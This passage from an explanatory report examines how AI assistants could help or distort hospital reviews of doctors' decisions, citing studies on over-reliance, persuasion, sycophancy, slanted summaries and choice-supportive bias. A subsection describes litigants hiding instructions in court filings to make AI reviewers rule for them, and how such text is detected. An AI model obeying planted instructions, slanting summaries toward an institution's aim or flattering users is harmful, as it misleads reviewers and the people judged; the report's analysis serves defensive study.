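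If the assistant works by asking questions, the hospital should find out whether it needs an AI, because a printed card with good questions would be cheaper and could not invent facts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a useful design for testing this. Before a group discussion, some participants spend seven minutes with an AI that helps them examine their views on a policy. Others answer three written questions covering the same ground, and a third set watches an unrelated video, so that everyone has the same delay. Comparing the AI with the written questions shows what the conversation adds, and comparing the written questions with the video shows what the questions add.

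A later round without the assistant would show whether its influence lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified tissue samples with recommendations from an AI that was wrong about one type of sample, then classified more without it. Their errors on that type in the later samples measured how much of the AI's bias they had absorbed. A hospital could likewise give its reviewers new files with swapped endings a month later, without the assistant, and see whether the gap returns or a bad habit from the assistant remains.

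To find out whether an assistant helped reviewers, researchers need to measure the reviewers' marks, because reviewers' own opinions may not match its effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation decision with an AI or another person, or decide without advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the AI group's donations did not differ from those of the other groups.

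Simulated reviewers can't replace human ones either. Those in Toubia and colleagues' study showed no significant outcome gap, so a test with them couldn't show that an assistant reduces one.

### How many reviewers a test needs

Showing that outcome bias exists is much easier than showing that an assistant reduces it. A gap of 0.78 points, with individual marks spread around the average by a standard deviation of about 1.3, takes roughly 44 reviewers in each of two groups to detect. This assumes the usual standards, which are an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the following formula express these standards. To detect an assistant that halves the gap, each of the four groups needs

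n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.3 / 0.39)² ≈ 350

or about 1,400 reviewers in total. Each group has to be eight times as large for two reasons. An effect half as large needs four times as many people, and comparing two gaps that are both uncertain doubles the number again. If the assistant reduced the gap by two thirds, as compulsory advice did in the taxi experiment, each group would need about 200 reviewers.

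Few hospitals have 1,400 reviewers, but a hospital can get more information from each reviewer by giving them several cases. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, each supervisor marked six cases, three with a good ending and three with a bad one. The researchers swapped the endings between supervisors, so nobody saw both versions of a case. Each supervisor's outcome gap was the difference between their own marks for good and bad endings, so it did not depend on how strict or lenient they generally were.

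The published statistics imply that these individual gaps averaged 1.01 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.24. Detecting a halving of the average gap would then take about 95 reviewers with the assistant and 95 without. If every reviewer marked six files with the assistant and six without, about 95 reviewers in total would be enough, and possibly fewer if people who are biased on one set of files are also biased on the other.

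When each reviewer works both with and without the assistant, what she learns from it on the first six files may affect how she marks the next six. If everyone starts without the assistant, this problem goes away, but improvement through practice then looks like a benefit of the assistant. The hospital can randomly decide who uses the assistant first and check whether the order makes a difference. It should also use as many different files as possible, since a result from twelve files may not hold for others.

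A hospital with 20 reviewers should not attempt this comparison alone. Even if each marked twelve files, the test could reliably detect only reductions of about 1.1 points or more, which is larger than the whole gap among the Dutch supervisors. An assistant that removed the bias completely could easily seem to have no effect, and chance could make a useless one look effective.

But about 15 reviewers marking six files each could detect a one-point gap, so even a small hospital can find out whether it has a problem. Several hospitals could also use the same files and instructions and combine their results. Ten hospitals with ten reviewers each would have enough people for the twelve-file design. They would need to decide in advance how to analyse the marks, and to publish the result whatever it is.

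While it waits for partners, a hospital can at least measure the assistant's own outcome gap on these files, which needs no reviewers, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. An assistant whose ratings don't change with the outcome may still fail to help people. But if an assistant rates the discharge lower when told that the patient later had a heart attack, and the file already contains all the relevant facts, it should not advise a reviewer who knows the result.

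## Keeping reviewers from over-relying on the assistant

An assistant that gives people the answer, as Pip did in the taxi experiment, can also mislead them, as Pip did with the magazine subscriptions. A reviewer who adopts an assistant's conclusions loses some of her own bias but takes on the assistant's errors. Whether her judgments improve overall depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how many of its errors she catches.

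### Telling over-reliance from justified reliance

A reviewer over-relies on an assistant when she accepts a wrong output that her own check would have caught. Suppose the assistant writes that the doctor in the invented case never opened the flagged tracing. The log shows that he opened it 40 minutes after the man arrived, so a reviewer who repeats the claim has over-relied. Now suppose the assistant reports that 2% of several thousand similar patients had a heart attack. The reviewer can't recount them, but if the hospital has tested the assistant's counting, she is justified in using the figure even if it later proves wrong.

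The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting a correct output without a good reason. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe the two errors as ends of a range of trust, and think designers should aim for the right amount of trust rather than the most.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. A reviewer's reliance can be graded by outcome, meaning whether the advice she followed turned out to be right, or by strategy, meaning whether following it was sensible given what she knew. A hospital that graded only by outcome would show outcome bias towards its own reviewers.

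Measuring reliance requires knowing which of the assistant's outputs were wrong. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The over-reliance rate includes mistakes she would have made without the assistant. To exclude them, the hospital has to record her answer before she sees the assistant's, then count how often she switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

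People can be good at deciding when to trust an AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes experiments in which people who had many chances to accept or reject advice adjusted sensibly to its accuracy. Some did this without feedback, by testing the AI on questions where they felt sure of their own answer. That method would work badly when bias has made a reviewer sure of the wrong answer. A reviewer who is certain that the heart attack was foreseeable will treat a correct estimate of 7% as a mistake, and will trust the assistant less in the cases where she most needs its help.

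### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures and knew which were wrong. Each person saw ten tables and accepted or rejected one figure for each. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven, four of which were wrong.

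People handled about two thirds of the seven correctly, while someone who accepted everything would have got 43% right. They caught 82% of the mixed-up digits and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the task's counting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Deference to the AI can't fully explain that last result. People needed to know a technical distinction to see that one figure was correct, and only 21% of answers on that table were right. The experiment also had no group working without AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many errors people would have made on their own.

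Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics. Reviewers will probably disagree with the assistant less often if a hospital form lets them agree in one click but requires a paragraph to disagree. Requiring one sentence for either answer would make both equally easy.

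A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy. Participants who had expressed a favourable view of AI a week earlier accepted more wrong figures and scored lower overall than sceptics, who rejected more correct ones. Scepticism is useful in a test where more than half of the figures are wrong, but with an assistant that makes one error in fifty files, it could cause more errors than it prevents.

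### Explanations that persuade

An assistant usually gives reasons along with its conclusion. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how those reasons affected 228 evaluators screening 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, working without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with the recommendation and a written justification.

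Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company's summary of the newest version of the study, reports that evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time. Evaluators who had not seen the recommendations made the same choice as the AI 54% of the time. The 21-point difference shows that the advice changed decisions, but not that it improved them.

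The researchers measured quality by comparing the decisions with experts' assessments of the entries. In the 2025 paper, evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without explanations, did better than those without AI, and the explanations brought no further improvement. The newest version, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reports an improvement only from recommendations without explanations. In both versions, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations without making them more accurate.

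Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when the AI wrongly rejected a good entry, evaluators overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and 40% of the time if they also saw a justification. The over-reliance rate therefore tripled, from 20% to 60%. He doesn't say how many good entries the AI wrongly rejected, so the rates may be imprecise.

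*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that explanations made no significant difference on criteria that evaluators could settle with facts, but on criteria that called for personal judgment, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts and non-experts responded alike. Whether a doctor examined a patient carefully enough is also a matter of judgment, so a reviewer has reason to be wary of an assistant's fluent criticism of the doctor.

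### Recording one's own judgment first

Reviewers can better resist such persuasion if they decide before seeing the advice. Smith School of Business' *Why Humans and AI Assistants Need Relationship Advice* calls this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. According to the article, such steps reduce over-reliance significantly more than explanations do, and even delaying the advice can help.

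Forced thinking doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings for people whose AI steered them towards a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. Half of those without a warning chose it, compared with 13% of those warned during the conversation. When the same warning came with a forced-thinking step, the result did not differ significantly from having no warning. However, the published statistics imply only about 200 participants across five groups, and the warnings with and without the step did not differ significantly from each other either. This is weak evidence against forced thinking, but a good reason to test any such step before adopting it.

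Thinking through every file before getting any help takes the reviewer time, and she may dislike doing it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. She may also rely too little on the assistant, because someone who has committed to a verdict may defend it against good advice. If she knew about the heart attack when she wrote her verdict, she would be defending her own bias. Judging first therefore works best in an outcome-blind review, where her first verdict comes from the redacted file.

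### Asking a second person

A colleague can also catch what the reviewer and the assistant have missed. Smith School of Business describes a study in which people saw a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. When the second opinion always appeared, people relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. When they could choose whether to ask a peer, the second opinion had the potential to reduce over-reliance without leading people to reject correct advice more often.

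A reviewer who is sure of her verdict may never ask for an optional second opinion, just as she may never consult an optional assistant. It may be sensible to leave second opinions optional in learning reviews and require them before a disciplinary finding, where their benefit outweighs the extra doubt they create about the assistant's advice.

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose a reviewer and an assistant each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, the same as either one alone.

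MIT researchers have modelled when an assistant makes a human-AI team more accurate and when it makes the team worse (Zewe, 2026, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*). People can mistake repeated evidence for an independent opinion, according to Nour (2026) in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*. This is a risk when a reviewer and an assistant have read the same incomplete notes. A colleague who checks the review should therefore form an opinion before seeing the reviewer's or the assistant's answer, and should look at records that neither of them used, if there are any.

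### Evidence without a verdict

The assistant could also find and arrange the evidence but leave the conclusion to the reviewer. Fok's theory that explanations are useful only if they let a person verify the answer supports this approach. Checking must also be easier than doing the task oneself. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as answering the question, and people accepted the AI's answer.

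A reviewer can check a statement like "He opened the tracing at 0:40" in seconds if it links to that line of the log, but checking a paragraph-long argument that the doctor paid too little attention to the tracing could take an hour.

In Benk and Miller's experiment, however, people were no more accurate with evidence alone than with a recommendation. If the assistant gives no verdict, reviewers also lose the direct advice that worked in the taxi experiment.

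Explanations may still help reviewers judge how sure to be. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports on a study in which explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better. A similar improvement among reviewers would help a committee decide which verdicts need a second look.

### Limiting the assistant to one step

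A hospital can also confine the assistant to one part of the review and check its work there. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve describes doing this in the first stage of its competitions. An AI tool passed or rejected the clear cases and sent the rest to staff. Staff then audited 80 of the tool's decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the other ten, the tool had passed an entry that staff rejected, which is the less harmful error because later stages can correct it.

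The tool's reasons were much less reliable than its decisions. When staff agreed that an entry should fail, they found at least one of its listed reasons incorrect 53% of the time. In a hospital, a reviewer could agree with the assistant that a discharge was poor and sign a report that criticises the doctor for something he didn't do. She therefore has to check each reason, even when she agrees with the conclusion.

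The restriction limits how much time the assistant saves. MIT Solve's staff still had to judge all the uncertain entries and rejected most of them. In the invented case, the assistant might compile the dated record and calculate the risk, since a person can check both, and leave the reviewer to judge whether the decision was careless. She would then get no direct help against outcome bias at the final step, so it becomes more important to hide the outcome until she has made her first judgment.

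### Planting errors to test the reviewers

To find out whether its own reviewers catch the assistant's errors, a hospital can plant some. Suppose a reviewer works through 200 files with the assistant, and the hospital has altered the assistant's output in 20 of them. For simplicity, the other 180 outputs are correct. Her results might look like this:

| | 20 planted errors | 180 correct outputs |
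|---|---|---|
| She accepts the output | 12 | 171 |
| She rejects the output | 8 | 9 |

She caught 8 of the 20 errors. If a reasonable check would have revealed all of them, her over-reliance rate is 60% (12 of 20). Her under-reliance rate is 5% (9 of 180). She handled 179 of the 200 files correctly, while someone who accepted everything without reading it would have handled 180 correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for telling which reviewers are checking.

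Twenty errors are too few for a precise result. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates compatible with 8 out of 20, runs from about 19% to 64%. If the reviewer caught 12 of 20 the next year, the improvement could easily be chance. If ten reviewers together caught 80 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%, but it would describe the group's catch rate, not any one reviewer's.

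The catch rate then gives an expected number of faulty reports. If the assistant makes a real error in 5% of files, about ten of 200 files will contain one. A reviewer who catches 40% of these errors lets about six through, and the interval of 19% to 64% corresponds to between about eight and four missed errors.

The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most digit errors but few violations of the counting rules, so a test made up of typing errors would overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. A hospital could plant a wrong time, a result from another patient, and a calculation that treats the tool's 60% detection rate as the man's risk.

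A test in which one output in ten is wrong may also keep reviewers more alert than their ordinary work does, so the measured 40% could be higher than the rate on an ordinary day. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the harder and more expensive it is to motivate people to oversee it. Planting errors regularly may counter this by giving reviewers something to find, but they have to know that the hospital does it, or they will feel tricked.

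The main expense is staff time. If writing and later removing each error takes 15 minutes, 20 errors take five hours, plus the time reviewers spend investigating them. A planted error must never affect a real verdict, so the hospital can use copies of closed files, or reveal each error as soon as the reviewer submits her assessment, before anyone acts on it.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

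Reviewers who use an assistant for years may become worse at catching its errors. *AI's impact on cognitive ability* (Cramer) describes an MIT study of how people recognise fake news and concludes that the more people leave the thinking to AI, the less capable they are alone. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a survey by Microsoft researchers in which workers who had more confidence in generative AI relied less on their own critical thinking. The survey can't show whether the confidence or the reduced critical thinking came first, and neither study concerned people who review decisions.

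Working with AI may also reduce motivation. Beck and colleagues cite research by S. Wu and others (2025) in which it improved people's immediate performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone.

A reviewer loses little by forgetting how to apply Bayes' rule by hand if tested software does it for her, but if she no longer notices that a note timed at 2:00 mentions a result from 2:10, she has lost the ability that protects her against the assistant's errors. A hospital could check for such losses by having each reviewer do one file in ten without the assistant and comparing the results with a panel's judgment over several years. One person's results would be as imprecise as the 8 out of 20, so the hospital should look for a decline across the whole group. Reviewing these files takes longer but keeps the reviewers in practice.

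### Who answers for the verdict

The reviewer signs the report, so she should answer for whatever she could have checked. If she wrote that the doctor never opened the tracing when the log in her file showed that he had, the assistant's mistake is no excuse. Writing down her own judgment before she sees the assistant's advice can protect her, because it is evidence that she did her own work. Similarly, jurors blamed a radiologist less often when he had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

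The hospital should be responsible for what the reviewer could not check. It chose the assistant, decided how many files she had to finish in a day, and decided whether to test the assistant's counting. If it has learned from planted errors that its reviewers miss 60% of the assistant's mistakes and has changed nothing, it could have foreseen a wrong verdict against a doctor. Whoever later judges the reviewer will know the verdict was wrong, and should consider what she could have found out when she signed it.

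The doctor also needs a way to challenge the verdict, so the hospital should keep the reviewer's first judgment, the assistant's output and the reviewer's final verdict, and give him all three if he appeals.

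## Preventing an assistant from steering the verdict

An assistant can steer a verdict through the facts, alternatives and base rates it selects, even if its output contains no false statements. Whoever configures the assistant or words the question can also steer the verdict. A doctor who appeals may therefore check the output against the file and find no errors, even though the review was unfair.

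### Two accurate briefings

Here are two briefings on the invented case. The first counts against the doctor:

> An AI tool flagged the man's heart tracing 12 minutes after he arrived. Flagged patients have a heart attack about twelve times as often as unflagged ones. The doctor overrode the flag one minute after a nurse interrupted him. Six minutes later he sent the man home without a second blood test.

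The second counts in his favour:

> The man's blood test was normal, and 98% of such patients do not have a heart attack. About eight in nine of the tool's alerts are false alarms. The doctor opened the tracing himself before he overrode the flag. He was looking after eleven other patients.

Both are true, and their figures come from the same count of 1,000 patients. Four choices produce the difference.

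| Choice | Against the doctor | For the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the record | The nurse's interruption, no second blood test | The normal blood test, eleven other patients |
| Alternative to discharge | Give one man a second blood test | Keep in 98 healthy people for every 12 heart attacks |
| Base rate | 11% with a flag against 0.9% without | 98% have no heart attack |
| Question | Why did he override a correct alert? | Could a doctor reasonably discharge a patient with a normal blood test? |

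Neither briefing includes the 7% risk for flagged patients whose tracing looks normal to the doctor, which is probably the figure the reviewer most needs.

The second briefing relies on remedies for hindsight bias, which would help the doctor just as much if he had carelessly discharged the man without examining him. The 98% figure applies to patients whom a doctor has examined properly, but an assistant can leave that condition out. Heart attacks follow 6% of careless discharges, three times the rate after proper examinations. The dated record can also make him look blameless, because it correctly shows that the older heart tracing never reached him but not whether he should have asked for it. A list of ten harmless causes of chest pain would lower a reader's estimate of the risk even if the doctor had never looked for a dangerous one.

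An institution can get a slanted summary from an assistant without asking for one. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) used 160 situations in which an institution informs someone about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each included three facts that favoured the institution's aim and three that counted against it. A language model summarised the facts once under neutral instructions and once as an employee of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. The model was not told how to pursue that aim.

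Across 12 models and settings, both versions kept nearly all the facts. Even in the worst case, the balance shifted by the equivalent of one fact in about every eleven summaries. The models mostly changed the order and wording. With GPT-5.4, a net fifth of fact mentions moved one step towards the institution's aim, as when a maximum of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". Software that checks whether every log entry appears in the record would not detect these changes.

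JANUS measured the summaries but not their effect on readers. It also gave the models only six facts, so there was little need to leave any out. Omission could matter much more when an assistant summarises a hospital file, because it has to leave out most of the file. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests language models on judicial work, treats omission and invention as separate risks because an output with no false content can still mislead.

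### How far conversation moves people

Conversation with an AI can change opinions more than conversation with a skilled person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for British policies in written chats. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

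The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, who averaged 54 words per reply compared with its usual 294. Its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. A reviewer who asks an assistant about the discharge and gets a page of points that all support one side is in a similar position.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on about 77,000 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

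Requiring accuracy helps but does not stop an assistant from misleading people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for it. Nearly all the theories were false. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The rise was smaller partly because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations.

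Belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, so the remaining rise did not depend on many false claims. Costello and colleagues think the model stressed suggestive facts and left out context, as the two briefings also do.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants that had been helpful earlier in the experiment were more persuasive later. After the final conversations, people's confidence in answers they had been unsure of rose from 21% to 76%, although only 47% of their answers were right. A reviewer who has just received an accurate timeline from an assistant may therefore give too much weight to its opinion of the doctor.

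None of these people were professionals reviewing a case file. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI's persuasive advantage over people was somewhat smaller when the audience knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0), so AI may have less influence on a doctor reviewing another doctor's decision.

### Whether warnings help

People seldom notice when an assistant steers them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% when an ordinary search page put them near the top. Only about 22% of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias.

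Telling people about the promotion and labelling each sponsored book reduced the figure to 55.5%, but that difference could be due to chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its intention persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but even fewer noticed.

General warnings about flattery may not reduce its influence either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that was told to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to repair the conflict. A reviewer warned about an assistant could likewise trust it less and still be swayed by its judgment.

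*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot argued for a policy in short conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved support by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure. Labelling it as AI made no difference (13.1 points), presumably because nearly everyone already knew. But the shift fell to 6.3 points among people who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

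Salvi and colleagues also used specific labels, which marked the sponsored books, but the labels had little effect. This may be because a sponsored book can still be good, whereas an instruction to conceal a goal gives people a reason to doubt the argument itself. The warning in the small hotel experiment also helped. A hospital should therefore show reviewers the assistant's actual instructions, but expect this to weaken any steering without removing it, since half of the effect remained in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

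### An assistant that agrees with the reviewer

An assistant can steer the verdict without anyone intending it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. If the reviewer mentions that the discharge looks careless, a sycophantic assistant will find reasons why it was. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026).

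An agreeable assistant can be better than no assistant and still worse than a neutral one, so two results on the harm of sycophancy that appear to conflict are compatible. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a past conflict with a sycophantic chatbot rated their own behaviour about one point more right than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary model, which was also somewhat sycophantic, narrowed people's differences compared with no chat at all.

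The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that their own model's sycophancy was about average, with no rise over time. When they instructed their model to flatter more, people converged less but ended up no further apart than people who had no chat.

Telling a model not to side with the user is unreliable. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic about users' disputes, it went from favouring the user to being significantly biased against them. Results were better when a fresh instance of the model received both accounts under random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". A hospital could do the same when a reviewer and a colleague disagree, so that the assistant cannot tell which opinion belongs to the person asking.

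### An assistant that reviews its own advice

Models also favour options that have already been chosen, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias in people. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for it in a 2025 conference paper, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. One model chose between two job candidates, each described by three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second model received the candidates and the decision, and explained what the neutral traits meant. Another model scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

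Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits more favourably than the rejected candidate's. In one comparison, the scores were 2.3 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one. Changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" widened the gap, with scores of 3.5 and −2.3. A group of 284 well-educated people was also biased, with scores of 2.1 and −2.2, and many of the models were less biased than they were. Larger models tended to be less biased in a related memory test.

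This matters when a hospital uses one assistant both to advise doctors and to review them. If the assistant had recommended sending the man home, its review might describe the six minutes between the override and the discharge as efficient. If it had recommended keeping him in and the doctor had refused, it might call the same six minutes hasty. This bias can lead the assistant to excuse doctors who follow its advice and fault those who overrule it, which would give doctors another reason to defer to it.

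Using a fresh copy of the model does not solve this, because the second model in the experiment was already separate and had learned only which candidate won. Instructions are also unreliable. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several prompts on four models, testing how accurately each model remembered the features of chosen and rejected options. In three of the four, a prompt that asked for counterfactual reasoning worsened the imbalance in memory for good features. Retraining on 2,500 balanced examples removed most of the bias, but a hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it.

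A hospital can use a model from another developer for reviews and leave out who recommended what. It can also give the assistant only the part of the file from before the doctor's override, ask what each fact suggests, and then reveal the doctor's decision. These steps follow from the experiments, but neither study tested them.

### Instructions hidden in the file

A party to the case can also try to steer the assistant by planting text in the documents it reads. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents as a single stream of text, and may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

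In 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, put instructions in tiny white type in his filings. The instructions told any AI reviewing the filings to agree with him, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The court did not use AI to read filings, and the text was found only because someone noticed odd white space on the page. Judge Walter Spader barred him from filing electronically but let the case continue.

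Spader objected that anyone who wants to influence a decision must do so openly, where the other side can respond. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) report that he compared the hidden text to a private communication with the judge. He cited a Brazilian court that had fined two lawyers 10% of the value of a claim for a similar attempt.

Models sometimes detect such text. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against him and, when asked, reported that it had seen the instructions and ignored them. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes a case in the Brazilian state of Bahia in which the court's AI system detected an attempt. These cases show little about how often models miss hidden text, because a successful attempt may never be discovered.

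In a hospital review, the risk is in documents that come from outside the record system, such as the doctor's statement, a family's complaint or an expert's report. Bush and Gray advise comparing the visible pages with the text software extracts from them. Ordinary software can do this and flag any differences for a person to check, because some hidden text is harmless, such as the layer that makes a scanned page searchable. The comparison won't catch visible instructions, so someone should also read these documents before the assistant does.

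### Who chooses the assistant and the questions

The choice of model can favour one side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six models pick a side on 220 questions with no correct answer, then asked each question again as a user who leaned one way. On public policy, three models mostly adopted the user's position, one pushed its own view and two usually reached no verdict.

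When users leaned against the side a model had picked, 46% of replies criticised only the user's position, compared with 16% when users leaned the same way as the model. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model did not disclose that it held a view. These results probably apply to some extent to judging whether a doctor examined a patient carefully enough, since that is also partly a matter of opinion.

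The doctor should not choose the assistant, because he could pick one that adopts its user's view. His department shouldn't choose it either, since it may prefer a verdict that blames him to one that blames its staffing. An outside body, such as a regulator, could approve one model and one set of instructions for every review. Nobody could then pick an assistant to get the verdict they want in a particular case, but any bias in the approved model would affect every doctor.

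The questions need the same protection. Pradhan and colleagues found that a model's replies changed when the user presented an issue as their own decision instead of someone else's. The hospital can write its questions before anyone opens the file and use the same ones for every discharge. One might be "What was the risk for patients with these findings, with and without the flag, and how many patients is each figure based on?" Answering that question would have required both briefings to include the figures they left out.

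Fixed questions can miss details specific to a case, so the reviewer should be able to add others, marking them as later additions and giving her reasons. The evidence for fixed questions is indirect, because none of these experiments compared them with free ones.

### Logs that both sides can read

The doctor, the patient's family and the hospital should have access to the same assistant and the same log. The log should contain the model's version, its standing instructions, every document it received, every question and every answer. Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily audit such systems without seeing their objectives and logs.

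The model's own explanation can't replace a log of its inputs. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested language models as judges of written answers and found that they often changed their verdicts because of superficial cues, such as an answer's supposed source, without acknowledging the cues. A log would at least record them.

The log should also include discarded answers. Suppose the assistant calls the discharge reasonable in 30% of runs. Someone who runs it ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one such answer. They could submit only that one, but the other nine would still be in the log.

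Someone outside the hospital can also use the logs to test its configuration directly with the method from JANUS. They run the same redacted files through the assistant twice, once under the hospital's standing instructions and once under neutral ones, and compare which facts come first and how the assistant words them. If the hospital's instructions consistently make doctors look better or worse, the hospital should change them.

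### A second model that argues the other way

A reviewer who has read one briefing can ask another model for the opposite case. When Pradhan and colleagues asked the six models to argue for a given side, all of them did so at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had picked themselves. Opposing arguments can also undo an earlier influence. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had the model correct its false claims, and belief in the theories fell below its starting level. A slanted selection of true statements may be harder to correct than false claims.

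Having models argue opposing sides has a serious weakness. If they can argue any side equally well, the reviewer can learn little about who is right from the strength of their arguments. Two equally fluent briefings could make a clearly negligent discharge look like a close call. Each model should therefore argue only from the dated record, link every claim to its log entry, and list the facts that count most against its own side. The reviewer can then check the record to see whether the doctor examined the man, instead of relying on the models' arguments.

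A strict length limit on the briefings is also sensible. The AI's lead over the debaters vanished when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so a limit may reduce how much the quantity of text sways the reviewer. Two short briefings are also quicker to check. The reviewer should read them only after recording her first judgment from the redacted file, and vary which side she reads first from case to case.

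## AI assistance in financial audits and their inspection

People who review financial audits have better records of what the decision-maker knew than hospital reviewers, who have to piece this together from notes, logs and interviews. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives investors an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. The auditor must document the evidence for that opinion in dated working papers and close the file soon after signing.

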